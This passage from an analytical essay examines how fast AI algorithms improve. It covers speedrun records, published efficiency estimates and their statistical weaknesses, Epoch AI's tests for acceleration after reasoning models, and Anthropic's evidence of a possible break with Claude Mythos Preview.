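Most attempts never appear in the list of records. One of METR's interviewees spent about three days trying around 30 ideas, and only one worked, a new form of attention that saved 3.1%. Very small gains can also be missed. The Yale students could not reliably detect an effect smaller than about 0.0014 in the final loss, because results from identical runs varied by that much. The published records are therefore a sample of successes large enough to notice, and are little help in estimating how often research fails.

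AI agents keep fuller logs, and at present the improvements they find are small. METR gave six models up to $10,000 each to improve a record from March 2026. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants, mostly by adjusting settings, and ended with a gain of about 1% that held up when METR repeated the runs. Opus 4.8 gained about 1.5%, while two older models gained nothing. Prime Intellect, a company that has sponsored computing time for contestants, released about 10,000 logs from agents working on a related contest for optimisers. Those agents were good at tuning settings and combining known methods but needed new human records to keep improving.

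New models may change that quickly. In a later comparison, Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, 18 models made 153 autonomous attempts at the optimiser contest. The best attempt, by Fable 5, needed 2,726 training steps, and the runner-up model's best needed 2,920. That difference of about 7% is close to the largest single-record gain in the main contest since early 2025, though the two contests measure different things.

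Some of the speedrun's discoveries also save compute in large models, even though the speedrun uses a tiny one. Developers of the large Chinese models GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2 adopted Muon. Jordan and colleagues also used the methods of October 2024 to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters, which matched the largest GPT-2 on a test of common sense. Training cost $233, compared with $576 for Karpathy's version, a saving of 2.5x. The same methods had saved about 3.5x on the small model, so the advantage shrank, but much of it remained in a model twelve times larger. *Modded-NanoGPT* says that other methods probably won't scale, particularly those that impose extra structure on the network.

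The speedrun can also understate how large discoveries are, which matters more for this question than the opposite error. Because the model is small and fixed, contestants have no reason to look for innovations that help only in large training runs. They all start with a Transformer, so the speedrun leaves out the largest known discovery, the Transformer itself. It also leaves out gains from better training data. In January 2025, one contestant trained the model in 2.77 minutes, faster than the official record, by changing how the text was divided into tokens, but the rules did not allow this. The speedrun is good evidence that refinements within an established design come in small steps, but it cannot show how often researchers find a better design.

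### Discoveries in older software

Older kinds of software have longer histories, some of which include changes of design. In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (2021), the survey of textbooks and research papers mentioned earlier, Sherry and Thompson traced 113 families of algorithms, each of which solves one standard problem. For each algorithm, they recorded how the number of steps it needs in the worst case depends on the size of the problem. Families had about eight algorithms on average, only a couple of which were more efficient than all earlier ones. About half of the families hardly improved, but 43% improved at least as fast as hardware on large problems, and 14% improved far faster.

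Sherry and Thompson's results support the view that a few large advances matter most. A typical algorithm family goes years without improving and then improves a lot at once. The size of the gain also depends on scale, as it does with the Transformer. If a new algorithm needs n · log₂ n steps for a problem of size n and the old one needed n², the saving is about 100x when n is 1,000 and about 50,000x when n is a million. But their method doesn't count improvements that leave the formula unchanged, such as code that runs twice as fast on problems of every size. It would miss nearly everything in the NanoGPT speedrun, so it makes progress look more uneven than users would find it.

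Katja Grace reached almost the opposite conclusion in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. She collected performance data on logic solvers, chess and Go, physics simulations, the factoring of large numbers, optimisation for planning, and machine learning, and found that improvements were mostly incremental and formed fairly smooth curves over periods of years. Chess programs, for example, gained around 50 Elo points a year for four decades, about half of it from hardware. Across the domains, better algorithms contributed roughly 50% to 100% as much as better hardware.

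Grace's evidence favours a steady trend, but she warned that some of her examples were well known because they had improved so much. Her smoothest curves also often came from averages. Logic solvers in recent competitions, for example, had become 5% to 15% faster a year overall, but their progress on particular problems varied widely. Averaging may also make a broad measure of AI capability look smooth, even if individual skills improve abruptly.

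AI Impacts, the research group that interviewed Hanson, searched for jumps in nearly 40 technology trends, such as the size of ships, the length of bridges and the power of explosives. Its researchers measured each advance by the number of years the same gain would have taken at the earlier rate of progress. Ten events, including the first nuclear weapons, clearly exceeded 100 years on at least one measure, and another 53 were smaller or less certain. Very large jumps are therefore possible, but they are probably less common in general than in this sample, because the researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain one. In computer chess, the largest jump they found between 1984 and 2018 was worth about four years.

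Stockfish is a free chess program whose developers test each proposed change in thousands of games on volunteers' computers and keep it only if the results show an improvement. Most successful changes add at most a few Elo points, but together they made Stockfish steadily stronger for years. Then, in August 2020, the developers added a small neural network to evaluate positions, using a technique from programs for shogi, or Japanese chess. This change added roughly 100 Elo points in their tests. At the average rate in Katja Grace's "Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains", that is about two years of progress from hardware and software together, or four from software alone. Stockfish's record of small improvements gave forecasters no reason to expect the jump that summer, because most of the work behind it had been done on shogi programs.

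## How well the yearly rate is known

Researchers' central estimates of the yearly rate of algorithmic progress range from under 3x to 20x or more, and most of the intervals around them are wide. Outsiders have no record of how much each change improved the largest language models, like the one Stockfish's developers have for their chess engine. Researchers therefore infer the rate from finished models, and they often have to guess how much compute was used to train them.

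### The published estimates

The usual figure of 3x a year comes from the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues. Their preferred equation gave a halving time of 8.4 months, or 2.7x a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months (6.3x to 1.8x a year). When they pooled the ten versions of the equation that predicted best, the central estimate hardly changed, but the interval widened to between 1.5 and 17.6 months (256x to 1.6x a year).

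The version that Ho and colleagues published at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, gives a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months for the doubling time of algorithmic efficiency, or 64x to 1.5x a year. Epoch AI's essay on software progress recalculates the interval with updated data and gives the same range as a 95% interval. Over four years, that range compounds to between about 5x and 17 million x.

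In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues estimated the yearly rate in several ways from one set of benchmark scores. Their main method, which estimates the effect of compute from families of similar models, gave 6x a year. Tracking the lowest training compute within each of ten narrow bands of capability gave rates from 2x to 400x, with a median of about 10x. A simple regression of capability on compute and release date gave 20x.

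Aaron Scher, who wrote the post on catch-up progress mentioned earlier, applied the capability-band method to models from 2023 to 2025, using a different index of benchmark scores. The median band improved by 16x a year, and a weighted average of the bands gave nearly 60x. His overall judgement was 20x.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, measured capability by METR's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time. They looked at how it rises with training compute within two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share the same algorithms. If time horizon is proportional to effective compute raised to a power γ, then

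g_Y = γ · (g_C + g_A), so g_A = g_Y / γ − g_C

where g_Y, g_C and g_A are the yearly log growth rates of time horizon, compute and algorithmic efficiency. Whatever growth compute cannot explain counts as algorithmic progress. Their estimate was about 3.5x a year, which Epoch AI's essay lists as 3x.

| Estimate | Data | Method | Yearly rate | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Prediction errors of about 230 models, 2012–2023 | Scaling law with a time term | 2.7x, usually rounded to 3x | 1.8x to 6.3x (95%), later 1.5x to 64x |
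| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Scores on 38 benchmarks | Effect of compute from three model families | 6x | 1x to 50x across families |
| Same | Same | Lowest compute in each capability band | 10x | 2x to 400x across bands |
| Same | Same | Simple regression | 20x | 7x to 40x (95%) |
| Scher, 2025 | Benchmark index, 2023–2025 | Lowest compute in each capability band | 16x median, 20x overall judgement | 2x to 200x (80%) |
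| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | Time horizons and compute, 2019–2025 | Growth that compute does not explain | 3.5x | 2x to 40x (95%) |
| Anson Ho, 2026 | Earlier estimates | Personal judgement, including post-training | 10x | 2x to 50x (80%) |

In Epoch AI's essay, Ho argues that different approaches probably wouldn't agree on several-fold yearly gains by coincidence. But he calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" and says his own guess might change from day to day. The approaches also overlap. Scher took his compute figures from Epoch AI, whose researchers led both studies by Ho and colleagues, and two of the estimates rely on the Llama 3.1 family. As Byrnes pointed out, similar numbers can measure different things. The speedrun's 1.6x a year is below Ho's 80% interval, but it also covers less, because the speedrun's rules exclude better data.

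### A constant rate by assumption

None of these estimates shows that the rate was constant. The clearest example is the equation that Ho and colleagues fitted in 2024. Written out in full, without the irreducible error that they left out in practice, their scaling law for parameters N and data D is

L = (A/N^α) · e^(−α · g_N · t) + (B/D^β) · e^(−β · g_D · t)

where t is the number of years since the start. Each year therefore multiplies the first term by one fixed fraction and the second by another. After t years, log-efficiency has risen by (g_N + g_D) · t. This is a straight line whatever the data look like, and fitting the equation only determines its slope.

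The estimated yearly decline is 0.4% for the parameter term and 3.6% for the data term. Dividing these by the exponents, 0.068 and 0.040, gives a g_N of 0.06 and a g_D of 0.90. Their sum, 0.96, corresponds to growth of about 2.6x a year. This combined rate differs significantly from zero, but neither decline does by itself. According to Epoch AI's essay, small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes shifted most of the gain from data to parameters.

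The equation explained about 91% of the variation in performance among models that the researchers had left out of the fit. When they removed algorithmic progress from the equation, it still explained about 88%, and the average squared error rose only from 0.049 to 0.063. Model size and data account for nearly all of the fit, so the 91% is not strong support for a steady trend.

A rough calculation shows that wrongly assuming steady progress would reduce the fit only slightly. Suppose all the progress came in a single jump halfway through the period, and researchers released models at an even pace. A straight line would still explain 75% of the variation in log-efficiency. Algorithmic progress adds only about three percentage points to the fit, so assuming a steady line in this case might lower the fit by about one point.

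Ho and colleagues tested for a structural break by splitting the data at the start of each year from 2016 to 2020 in turn and letting the rate differ before and after the split. Progress was faster after the split every time. The difference was usually slight, but it was very pronounced for the 2017 split. The Transformer was introduced that year, but their data from before 2017 are also sparse. They concluded that there was no strong evidence of a drastic acceleration and warned that the test could have missed smaller changes. The test allowed for only one change of rate, so it could not show whether progress varied from year to year.

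They also let the exponents α and β change over time, so that gains could depend on scale. When this was the only form of progress in the equation, it predicted about as poorly as an equation with no progress. Giving Transformers separate exponents did not improve predictions either. This is some evidence against Gundlach and colleagues' finding that the Transformer's advantage grows with compute. But differences in exponents are hard to detect in data from many laboratories with different methods, and the controlled experiments measured them directly, though only at small scale.

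The estimate by Whitfill and colleagues does not test whether progress is steady either, because their theory assumes constant growth in compute and time horizon. The capability-band method does not make that assumption, but it fits each line to only a few models.

### Too few models

Developers often keep their training compute secret, and many benchmarks become too easy within a year or two. Even in the 2024 study, which used older and better documented models, Ho and colleagues had enough information on only about 60% of the more than 400 models they collected. Their total gain of 22,000x is an extrapolation, and they found no direct example of even a 10,000x gain. When they left out Transformers, the halving time was still close to nine months, but the confidence interval included zero progress.

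The main estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* depends on just 12 models, four from each of three generations of Meta's Llama. The researchers used them to estimate k, the rise in capability when training compute grows by a factor of e. Capability at fixed compute rose by 0.297 points a year, and the average k was 0.168, so the yearly gain was e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6x. Because k is in the exponent, small differences in k change the estimate a lot. The second Llama generation's k of 0.20 gave 4x a year, while Llama 3.1's k of 0.12 gave 20x. The researchers could not explain why Llama 3.1 was different.

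Estimating k from every model with known compute gives 0.22 and lowers the rate to 2.7x a year, with an interval of 1.1x to 6.5x. This uses far more data but introduces a bias. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms, so the estimate attributes some of the algorithmic improvement to compute.

Comparing two models directly can produce even larger errors. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and GPT-5 performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. If a month of algorithmic progress explained the whole gap, the yearly rate would be 5¹², or about 244 million times. At 3x a year, a month of progress would reduce the compute needed by less than 10%, so nearly all of the fivefold gap must come from differences between the two companies or from errors in the compute estimates.

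Longer intervals reduce this distortion. Suppose two laboratories both improve by 3x a year, but one is always five times as efficient as the other. A researcher who compares the weaker laboratory's older model with the stronger one's newer model would measure these rates:

| Time between the models | Measured yearly rate |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 732 million x |
| 1 year | 15x |
| 4 years | 4.5x |
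| 9 years | 3.6x |

Scher found a similar outlier of 30,000x a year in a capability band that xAI's Grok 3 was the first to reach. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later, with much less estimated compute. Grok 3 was not the only cause, because the rate stayed very high when he removed it. Across all the bands, removing both Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model reduced his weighted average from 57x to 44x but left the median at 16x. The median is the safer summary, because one extreme band barely affects it.

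### When better laboratories use more compute, or less

More data would not correct every error. Whitfill points out that researchers cannot observe the quality of each model's algorithms (*Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, 2025). If that quality is related to how much compute a laboratory uses, a regression attributes part of one's effect to the other.

Suppose efficiency truly grows 3x a year and compute grows 4.1x. Among models released at the same time, those with more compute also tend to have better algorithms. Say that a model with ten times the compute performs as well as one with 16 times the compute and average algorithms (10^1.2). The regression attributes all of this advantage to compute, so it overestimates the effect of compute by 20%. It then attributes too much of the improvement over time to growing compute and too little to algorithms:

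estimated log rate = (ln 3 − 0.2 × ln 4.1) / 1.2 = 0.68

This is only 2.0x a year. If the laboratories with less compute have the better algorithms instead, and the bias is equally strong, the signs reverse:

estimated log rate = (ln 3 + 0.2 × ln 4.1) / 0.8 = 1.73

The same data-generating process would then appear to show a rate of 5.6x a year. In a simple simulation, Whitfill found errors of up to a factor of four in either direction.

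The published estimates could be too low or too high. A well-funded laboratory can afford both large training runs and the best researchers, which would make the estimates too low. But a laboratory with weaker methods may use extra compute to keep up, and one with little compute has more reason to be efficient, which would make them too high. The comparison between GPT-5 and Grok 4 fits the second pattern.

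Whitfill suggested, based on experimental results, that the 2024 estimate may be nine times too high, though he considered the evidence weak. In Epoch AI's essay, Ho describes this as growth up to nine times slower and calls the objection potentially devastating. If he means the log growth rate, 3x a year would become 1.13x.

One result in the 2024 study also suggests that its estimate of the yearly rate is too high. Ho and colleagues' fit implies that error is roughly inversely proportional to the 20th root of compute, a much weaker effect than DeepMind found in its Chinchilla experiments. Ho and colleagues suspected that the difference came from the range of model sizes in their data. If the fit understates the effect of compute, it attributes too much of the progress to algorithms.

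### Data, distillation and post-training

Better training data counts as algorithmic progress under the broad definition, but it can raise a test score by more than it raises general capability. The 2024 study measured how well models predict text from Wikipedia and newspaper articles. Ho and colleagues cite an experiment in which adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text to the training data of a 1.3-billion-parameter model reduced its perplexity on the Wikipedia test from 8.27 to 5.59. Perplexity is e^L, where L is the average prediction error. They estimate that a year of algorithmic progress reduces perplexity by about 10%, so this one change in the data reduced it as much as almost four years of progress would. They expected this problem to affect only a few models in their data set, mainly early ones such as GPT-2, which was not trained on Wikipedia.

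Developers may also train their models to do well on popular benchmarks. Ho and colleagues checked for this by comparing benchmarks whose results leading laboratories had publicized with those whose results they had not. Models scored 0.12 capability points higher on the publicized ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But with a k of 0.168, 0.12 points equals a doubling of training compute. If such an advantage built up over two years, it would inflate the measured yearly rate by a factor of 1.4. The test is evidence against very large distortions but does not rule out one of this size.

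Distillation and synthetic data make it harder to count training compute. Suppose a laboratory spends 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP on a large model and uses its outputs to train a small one with 10²⁴ FLOP. Researchers usually count only the second figure, so the small model appears to need a tenth of the compute that the whole process used. That is reasonable for studying catch-up progress, which is why Scher kept distilled models in his data, but it is misleading for forecasting the frontier.

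The main estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* excludes distilled models. Including them changed the rate only from 6x to 5x a year, which suggests that distillation isn't the main reason for such high estimates. But laboratories often don't disclose which models they distilled. The researchers thought that even OpenAI's o3, a frontier model, might have learned partly from GPT-4.5. They also couldn't tell how much synthetic data recent models used.

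Omitting post-training can make the estimates too low or too high. The 2024 study excludes it, so its 3x estimate misses a large part of recent progress. The benchmark studies include some of the capability gains from post-training but usually count only the compute for pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. If a developer used as much compute for post-training as for pre-training, counting only the latter would make the model look twice as efficient as it was. Scher thought post-training used less than 10% as much compute as pre-training for most models in his data, with exceptions such as Grok 4.

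There is no good public data on how fast post-training has improved. Epoch AI's essay cites a gain of roughly 10x from early reasoning models on science and mathematics benchmarks, but that is a one-time gain, not a yearly rate. Anthropic has given an informal figure of 3x a year without giving its reasoning. Multiplying that by 3x for pre-training gives 9x, close to Ho's best guess, but the result is only as reliable as the informal figure.

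### Uneven years or noisy data?

A forecaster needs to know how much of the scatter around a trend line reflects real variation in progress. For any one model, measured log-efficiency is

x = G(t) + u + e

where G(t) is the average for the field at the time, u is how far the laboratory is ahead of or behind that average, and e is measurement error. Progress is steady if G rises by about the same amount every year. But researchers observe only x, and both u and e can hide the yearly changes in G.

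If the typical error in measured efficiency is a factor of two, and laboratories typically differ from the average by a factor of three, the combined standard deviation on the natural log scale is √(0.69² + 1.10²) = 1.30. These factors are illustrative guesses, but the fivefold gap between GPT-5 and Grok 4 makes them plausible. With ten independent models a year, the change between two yearly averages has a standard error of 1.30 × √(2/10) = 0.58.

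The field described earlier with fifty small discoveries a year had a true yearly standard deviation of 0.26, and the one with five larger discoveries had 0.83. The error of 0.58 would raise the measured values to 0.64 and 1.01. Nine yearly changes would determine each value only to within about 25%, so the two ranges would overlap. A decade of such data could not reliably distinguish a steady field from a very uneven one, even if researchers knew exactly how large the errors were. In practice they don't, and laboratories also enter and leave the sample.

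The average over a decade is easier to estimate, because errors of this kind matter less as the period gets longer. Existing data support a long-run average of perhaps a few-fold gain per year, although Whitfill's argument means even this could be too high. Differences between laboratories are visible only in occasional comparisons, such as GPT-5 with Grok 4, and researchers cannot separate them from errors in the compute estimates. No usable public estimate exists for year-to-year variation at the frontier.

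The published intervals, such as 1.5x to 64x, express uncertainty about the average rate of efficiency growth. They do not measure how much the rate varied from year to year, so a forecast has to allow for that variation separately.

Retraining old and new methods under the same conditions would improve estimates of the yearly rate more than collecting more scores. It removes differences between laboratories, and repeated runs show how large the measurement error is. Hernandez and Brown did this for image recognition, and the NanoGPT contestants do it for every record. For large language models, researchers would have to retrain each year's best methods at several sizes, with that year's data and post-training. The leading laboratories could probably do much of this from their own archives, but they have not published such results.

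## Whether the trend has held since 2024

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. By February 2025 DeepSeek, Google and Anthropic had released reasoning models too. These models are the best recent test of whether a new kind of discovery can break the trend in algorithmic progress.

Most of the evidence since 2024 comes from capability scores, which rise with better algorithms but also with more training compute and more spending on running the models. A change in how fast the scores rise is therefore only indirect evidence about algorithmic efficiency.

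Faster growth in training compute could by itself produce a large bend in the ECI trend. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that multiplying training compute by e adds 6.5 ECI points. In the data below, ECI growth sped up from 6 to 14 points a year. If the estimate is right, that requires the annual growth factor of effective compute to be multiplied by e^(8/6.5), or 3.4. Faster algorithmic progress could explain the whole increase, but so could training compute growing 4.1x a year instead of 1.2x, with efficiency improving at the same rate throughout.

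### Eight curves and four measures

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for a bend in four measures. They were the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that models solve by writing code. The researchers fitted eight curves to each, where y is the score and t the time in years:

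| Curve | Form |
|---|---|
| Single line | y = a + bt |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest |
| Piecewise line | A line with at most one bend, placed where the data suggest |
| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c · ln t) |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 |
| Exponential | y = a + b · e^(ct) |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t), which reaches infinity at a finite date |

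A flexible curve can fit past data closely and still forecast badly, so Epoch AI judged the curves by their predictions. It fitted each curve to the earliest four or five models, at minimum, and measured the curve's error on later models. It then added one observation at a time, refitting the curve and measuring the error again, until it had used all the data. It had decided beforehand to rank the curves by their error over the six months after the data used for each fit.

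Progress had sped up on three of the four measures, and the best predictor across them was a split between reasoning models and other models. Reasoning models started above the trend line for other models and then improved two to three times as fast. The conclusion held under other ways of preparing the data, such as using only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

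The exact shape of the acceleration is much less certain. Several of the accelerating curves predicted nearly as well as the split. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, an independent reanalysis of the time-horizon results, similarly found four reasonable curves that fit the data equally well but give very different forecasts. Epoch AI also split the models into two groups after it knew that reasoning models had arrived, and nobody could have drawn the second line in mid-2024. The split's success is therefore evidence that a break happened, but not that a forecaster could have predicted one.

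WeirdML scores showed no acceleration, and a single trend line predicted them best. Models get only five attempts at each problem and cannot use outside tools, and developers have not concentrated their recent training on tasks like these. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a break in the trend hard to detect, so the result is weak evidence that the pace of progress stayed the same.

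It does suggest a limit to the other three results, which come mostly from programming and mathematics. A computer can check answers in these subjects, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning, the kind of training that reasoning models rely on. Progress may have sped up less in work that is harder to check.

It is also unclear whether reasoning itself caused the whole change. Developers began to use more reinforcement learning and to let models compute for longer before answering within the same few months. If a model scores higher because it runs for longer, users pay for the extra computation with every answer, whereas a cheaper training method permanently lowers the cost of training.

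### How large the reasoning gain was

Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated the efficiency gain from reasoning models in August 2025. They found that reasoning models were as big an improvement as the Transformer on at least some benchmarks, according to *AI software progress*, Epoch AI's list of its research on the subject. Ho's essay later put the gain at roughly 10x.

That is slightly more than the 7.2x that Ho and colleagues estimate for the Transformer, but on a log scale it is only 39% of the 352x in Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction.

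A sudden 10x gain would equal about two years of progress at 3x a year. The initial jump looks much smaller across a broader set of tests. When the first reasoning models appeared, Epoch AI's trend line for them was 4.7 ECI points above its line for other models. That is a gain of about 2x, at 6.5 points for each factor of e. The conversion is rough, and these models were early versions of the method, but the difference suggests that the 10x gain applies mainly to the subjects where reasoning helps most.

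### The frontier since September 2024

Epoch AI later fitted one line to the 13 reasoning models that had set an ECI record and another to ten record-setting models without reasoning, using data up to 1 September 2026. The line for reasoning models rises by 14 ECI points a year and the other by 6.

The older line would have predicted too little progress. Extended to June 2026, it gives a score of about 144, but Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 that month. At the old rate, models would not have reached that score until 2029.

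The contrast between the two slopes still exaggerates the effect of reasoning. The older line starts with GPT-4 in March 2023, and the next model to set a record, Claude 3 Opus, scored only 0.3 points more almost a year later. Over the following year, the non-reasoning record rose by 11 points, from 126.5 to GPT-4.5's 137.6. Some of that gain came from compute, since GPT-4.5 used more training compute than even GPT-5. But even if we stop at Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024, the record rose at a rate of 12 points a year.

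In 2024, models without reasoning were already improving almost as fast as reasoning models have since. Either progress sped up some months before the first reasoning model, or the flat year after GPT-4 was partly a measurement error. GPT-4's score has a 90% interval of 121 to 130, which is wide enough to allow the second explanation. The jump in level when reasoning models arrived is easier to see than the change in slope.

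The newer line itself has been very steady so far:

| Record-setting model | Release | ECI | Distance from the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | −0.7 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | +1.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 144.6 | −0.4 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | +1.4 |
| o3-pro | June 2025 | 147.5 | −0.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | 150.3 | −2.2 |
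| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | −1.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | +0.1 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | 156.2 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.6 | +0.3 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | +1.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | +0.5 |

The standard deviation of these distances is about 1.2 points, or one month of progress. GPT-5 Pro, the furthest from the line, was less than two months behind it. Most scores have 90% intervals several points wide, so measurement error alone could explain the scatter. The table shows no sign of real variation in the pace, but it covers less than two years and includes only models that set a record.

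Progress looks less regular over shorter periods. The record rose by 9.5 points a year from o1 to GPT-5 Pro, and by 21 points a year from GPT-5 Pro to GPT-5.5 Pro. These dates exaggerate the difference because they pick out the high and low points. But in October 2025, just before the fastest half-year of progress, a forecaster who compared the latest record with o1 would have had reason to think that progress was slowing.

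No model beat Fable 5 during the rest of that summer. By the end of August the record was about 2.5 points below the line, or two months behind. Then in mid-September Epoch AI reported a score of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, close to the line's value of 165.8 for that date. This comparison is accurate only to within a point or so, because scores shift slightly each time Epoch AI recalculates the index.

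Progress has also been uneven across subjects, which the average doesn't show. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics version of the index, but it scored 164 on the software-engineering version, below Claude Fable 5.1's 167.

By the time Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra led the index in November 2026, Epoch AI had changed how it calculates the scores, according to Epoch AI's *Publications*. The index assumes that a model's expected score on a benchmark is

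1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α determines how quickly scores rise with capability. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles with an α of 0.21, a model needs about 13 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80%. On WeirdML, with an α of 0.08, it needs about 35. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, the new version estimates all three quantities together by Bayesian methods and gives a range of plausible values for each. Anyone who tracks the trend should refit the whole series with the new scores, because a line that joins old scores to new ones could bend at the join for no other reason.

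Better statistics cannot make up for a shortage of hard tests. *a benchmark is a sensor* illustrates this with a simplified model of the same kind. In it, a score of 50% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, determines an AI model's ECI to within about 0.75 points. A score of 95% determines it only to within about 4 points, which is more than three months of progress at the current rate. As AI models master the existing benchmarks, a real change in the trend will become harder to tell from noise.

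Epoch AI's trend line reaches 170 on 1 January 2027, with a 90% prediction interval of 166 to 176. The interval accounts for error in the scores and scatter around the line, but not for a change in the trend. A forecast made the same way from models released before September 2024 would have missed the most important development that followed.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic reported a possible second break. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview introduced a way to check whether the company's own models were improving faster than before. Anthropic built its own version of the ECI from about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, so its scores are not comparable with the public ones. It then chose a breakpoint from among the models that had advanced its own frontier and fitted a line to those on each side. The slope ratio is the later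 slope divided by the earlier one, so a ratio of 1 means the pace did not change.

Anthropic tried each of the three models before Mythos Preview as the breakpoint and found that growth after the break was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before it. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. With the break one model later, at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4.

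The size of the ratio means little, because Mythos Preview is the only model after the later breakpoint. A model well above the old line will produce a steep slope if it comes soon after the previous model, whether progress has sped up permanently or jumped once. Anthropic wrote that it did not know whether the faster trend would continue. It also had few benchmarks hard enough to measure the new model precisely, and the size of the bend changed considerably when Anthropic altered the data or the method.

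Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to specific advances by its human researchers, who said in interviews that the AI models of the time had not helped them significantly. If so, the gains fit the heavy-tail view, which predicts large discoveries that no trend line could anticipate. But Anthropic has not said what the advances were. It called this account its most direct evidence and also the hardest to substantiate in public, though it gave external reviewers more detail. The company also had a stake in whether AI had contributed, because its safety policy has a threshold for AI that doubles the pace of progress.

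Nine days after Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7. In that model's system card, it fitted a line to the eight frontier models up to Opus 4.6, which rose by 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above this line and Opus 4.7 about 1.0 point above it, which was within the usual error. Dividing by the slope turns these distances into time:

5.8 / 13.6 = 0.43 years, or about five months

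1.0 / 13.6 = 0.07 years, or just under one month

The return to the trend line makes a lasting change of slope across all of Anthropic's models less likely, but the jump still counts because Mythos Preview remained the more capable model. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz attributed the jump to Mythos Preview's larger size and took its distance from the line as a rough measure of how much the extra size contributed.

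If Mowshowitz is right, much of the five-month jump came from physical compute and is not algorithmic progress. If Anthropic is right, its researchers found something worth several months of ordinary progress. Both explanations could be true, since some innovations save more compute in larger models. The ordinary result for Opus 4.7 counts somewhat against a discovery that improves models of every size, but nine days is a short gap, and Anthropic may have fixed the design of Opus 4.7 before the discovery was ready to use.

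Later releases are also ambiguous. Opus 4.8 did not pass Mythos Preview either, according to Anthropic's system card of 28 May 2026. Twelve days later, Anthropic released a new model in two configurations, Mythos 5 for a few trusted partners and Fable 5, with more safeguards, for everyone else. Fable 5 scored 4.8 points higher than Opus 4.8 on Epoch AI's public index, which is about four months of progress at 14 points a year. That looks like another gain from moving to a different class of model, but the Opus line nearly closed the gap about six weeks later, when Opus 5 came within a point of Fable 5 in late July.

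The faster trend did not change again across the field as a whole. Epoch AI's public table has no score for Mythos Preview, but GPT-5.5 Pro, Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra, which all came later, were within two points of the line that began in 2024. A jump that changed one company's trend by a factor of two or more had little effect on the field's record scores, which several companies take turns setting.

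### Aschenbrenner's forecasts

Aschenbrenner made his forecasts three months before the first reasoning models appeared. He expected algorithmic progress and larger training runs to each increase effective compute by half an order of magnitude (3.2x) a year, for a combined 10x a year.

A retrospective from June 2025 concluded that his estimates mostly held up. Global investment in AI, chip production and electricity use were on track. Revenue was several months behind his forecast, and the largest single computing clusters were as small as a third of the size he had forecast. The retrospective estimated that xAI's Grok 3 used more than twice the training compute his trend predicted, while models from OpenAI and Anthropic seemed to be a factor of two or three below the trend, though most of those compute figures are guesses.

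A dating error weakens the retrospective's conclusion that algorithmic progress was close to Aschenbrenner's half an order of magnitude (about 3.2x) a year. The retrospective multiplied cautious estimates of the gains from better optimisers (1.5x), mixture of experts (2x) and better data (1.2x) to get about 3.6x. More optimistic estimates for the same three gave about 11x. It then spread these gains over "the 15 months since GPT-4", but GPT-4 had come out 27 months earlier, in March 2023. Over 27 months, the gains amount to 1.8x to 2.9x a year, which is below Aschenbrenner's 3.2x but within the wide range he gave.

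Even the lower figures rest on weak evidence. They come from multiplying separate gains together, a method that overstated the total in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments. One reader objected that many new optimisers are said to save a lot of compute, but few are used in a major training run. The figures probably also miss some gains, because the leading laboratories keep their best methods secret.

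ECI scores allow a rough check through September 2026. The highest score rose by about 40 points in the three and a half years from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra. Aschenbrenner's forecast of 10x growth in effective compute a year implies about 3,200x over that time. If each e-fold increase in effective compute adds 6.5 ECI points, a 40-point rise corresponds to only about 470x. But the Llama model families that Ho and colleagues studied suggested that compute has about a quarter less effect on capability. At 5 points per e-fold increase, the same rise corresponds to about 3,000x, close to the forecast.

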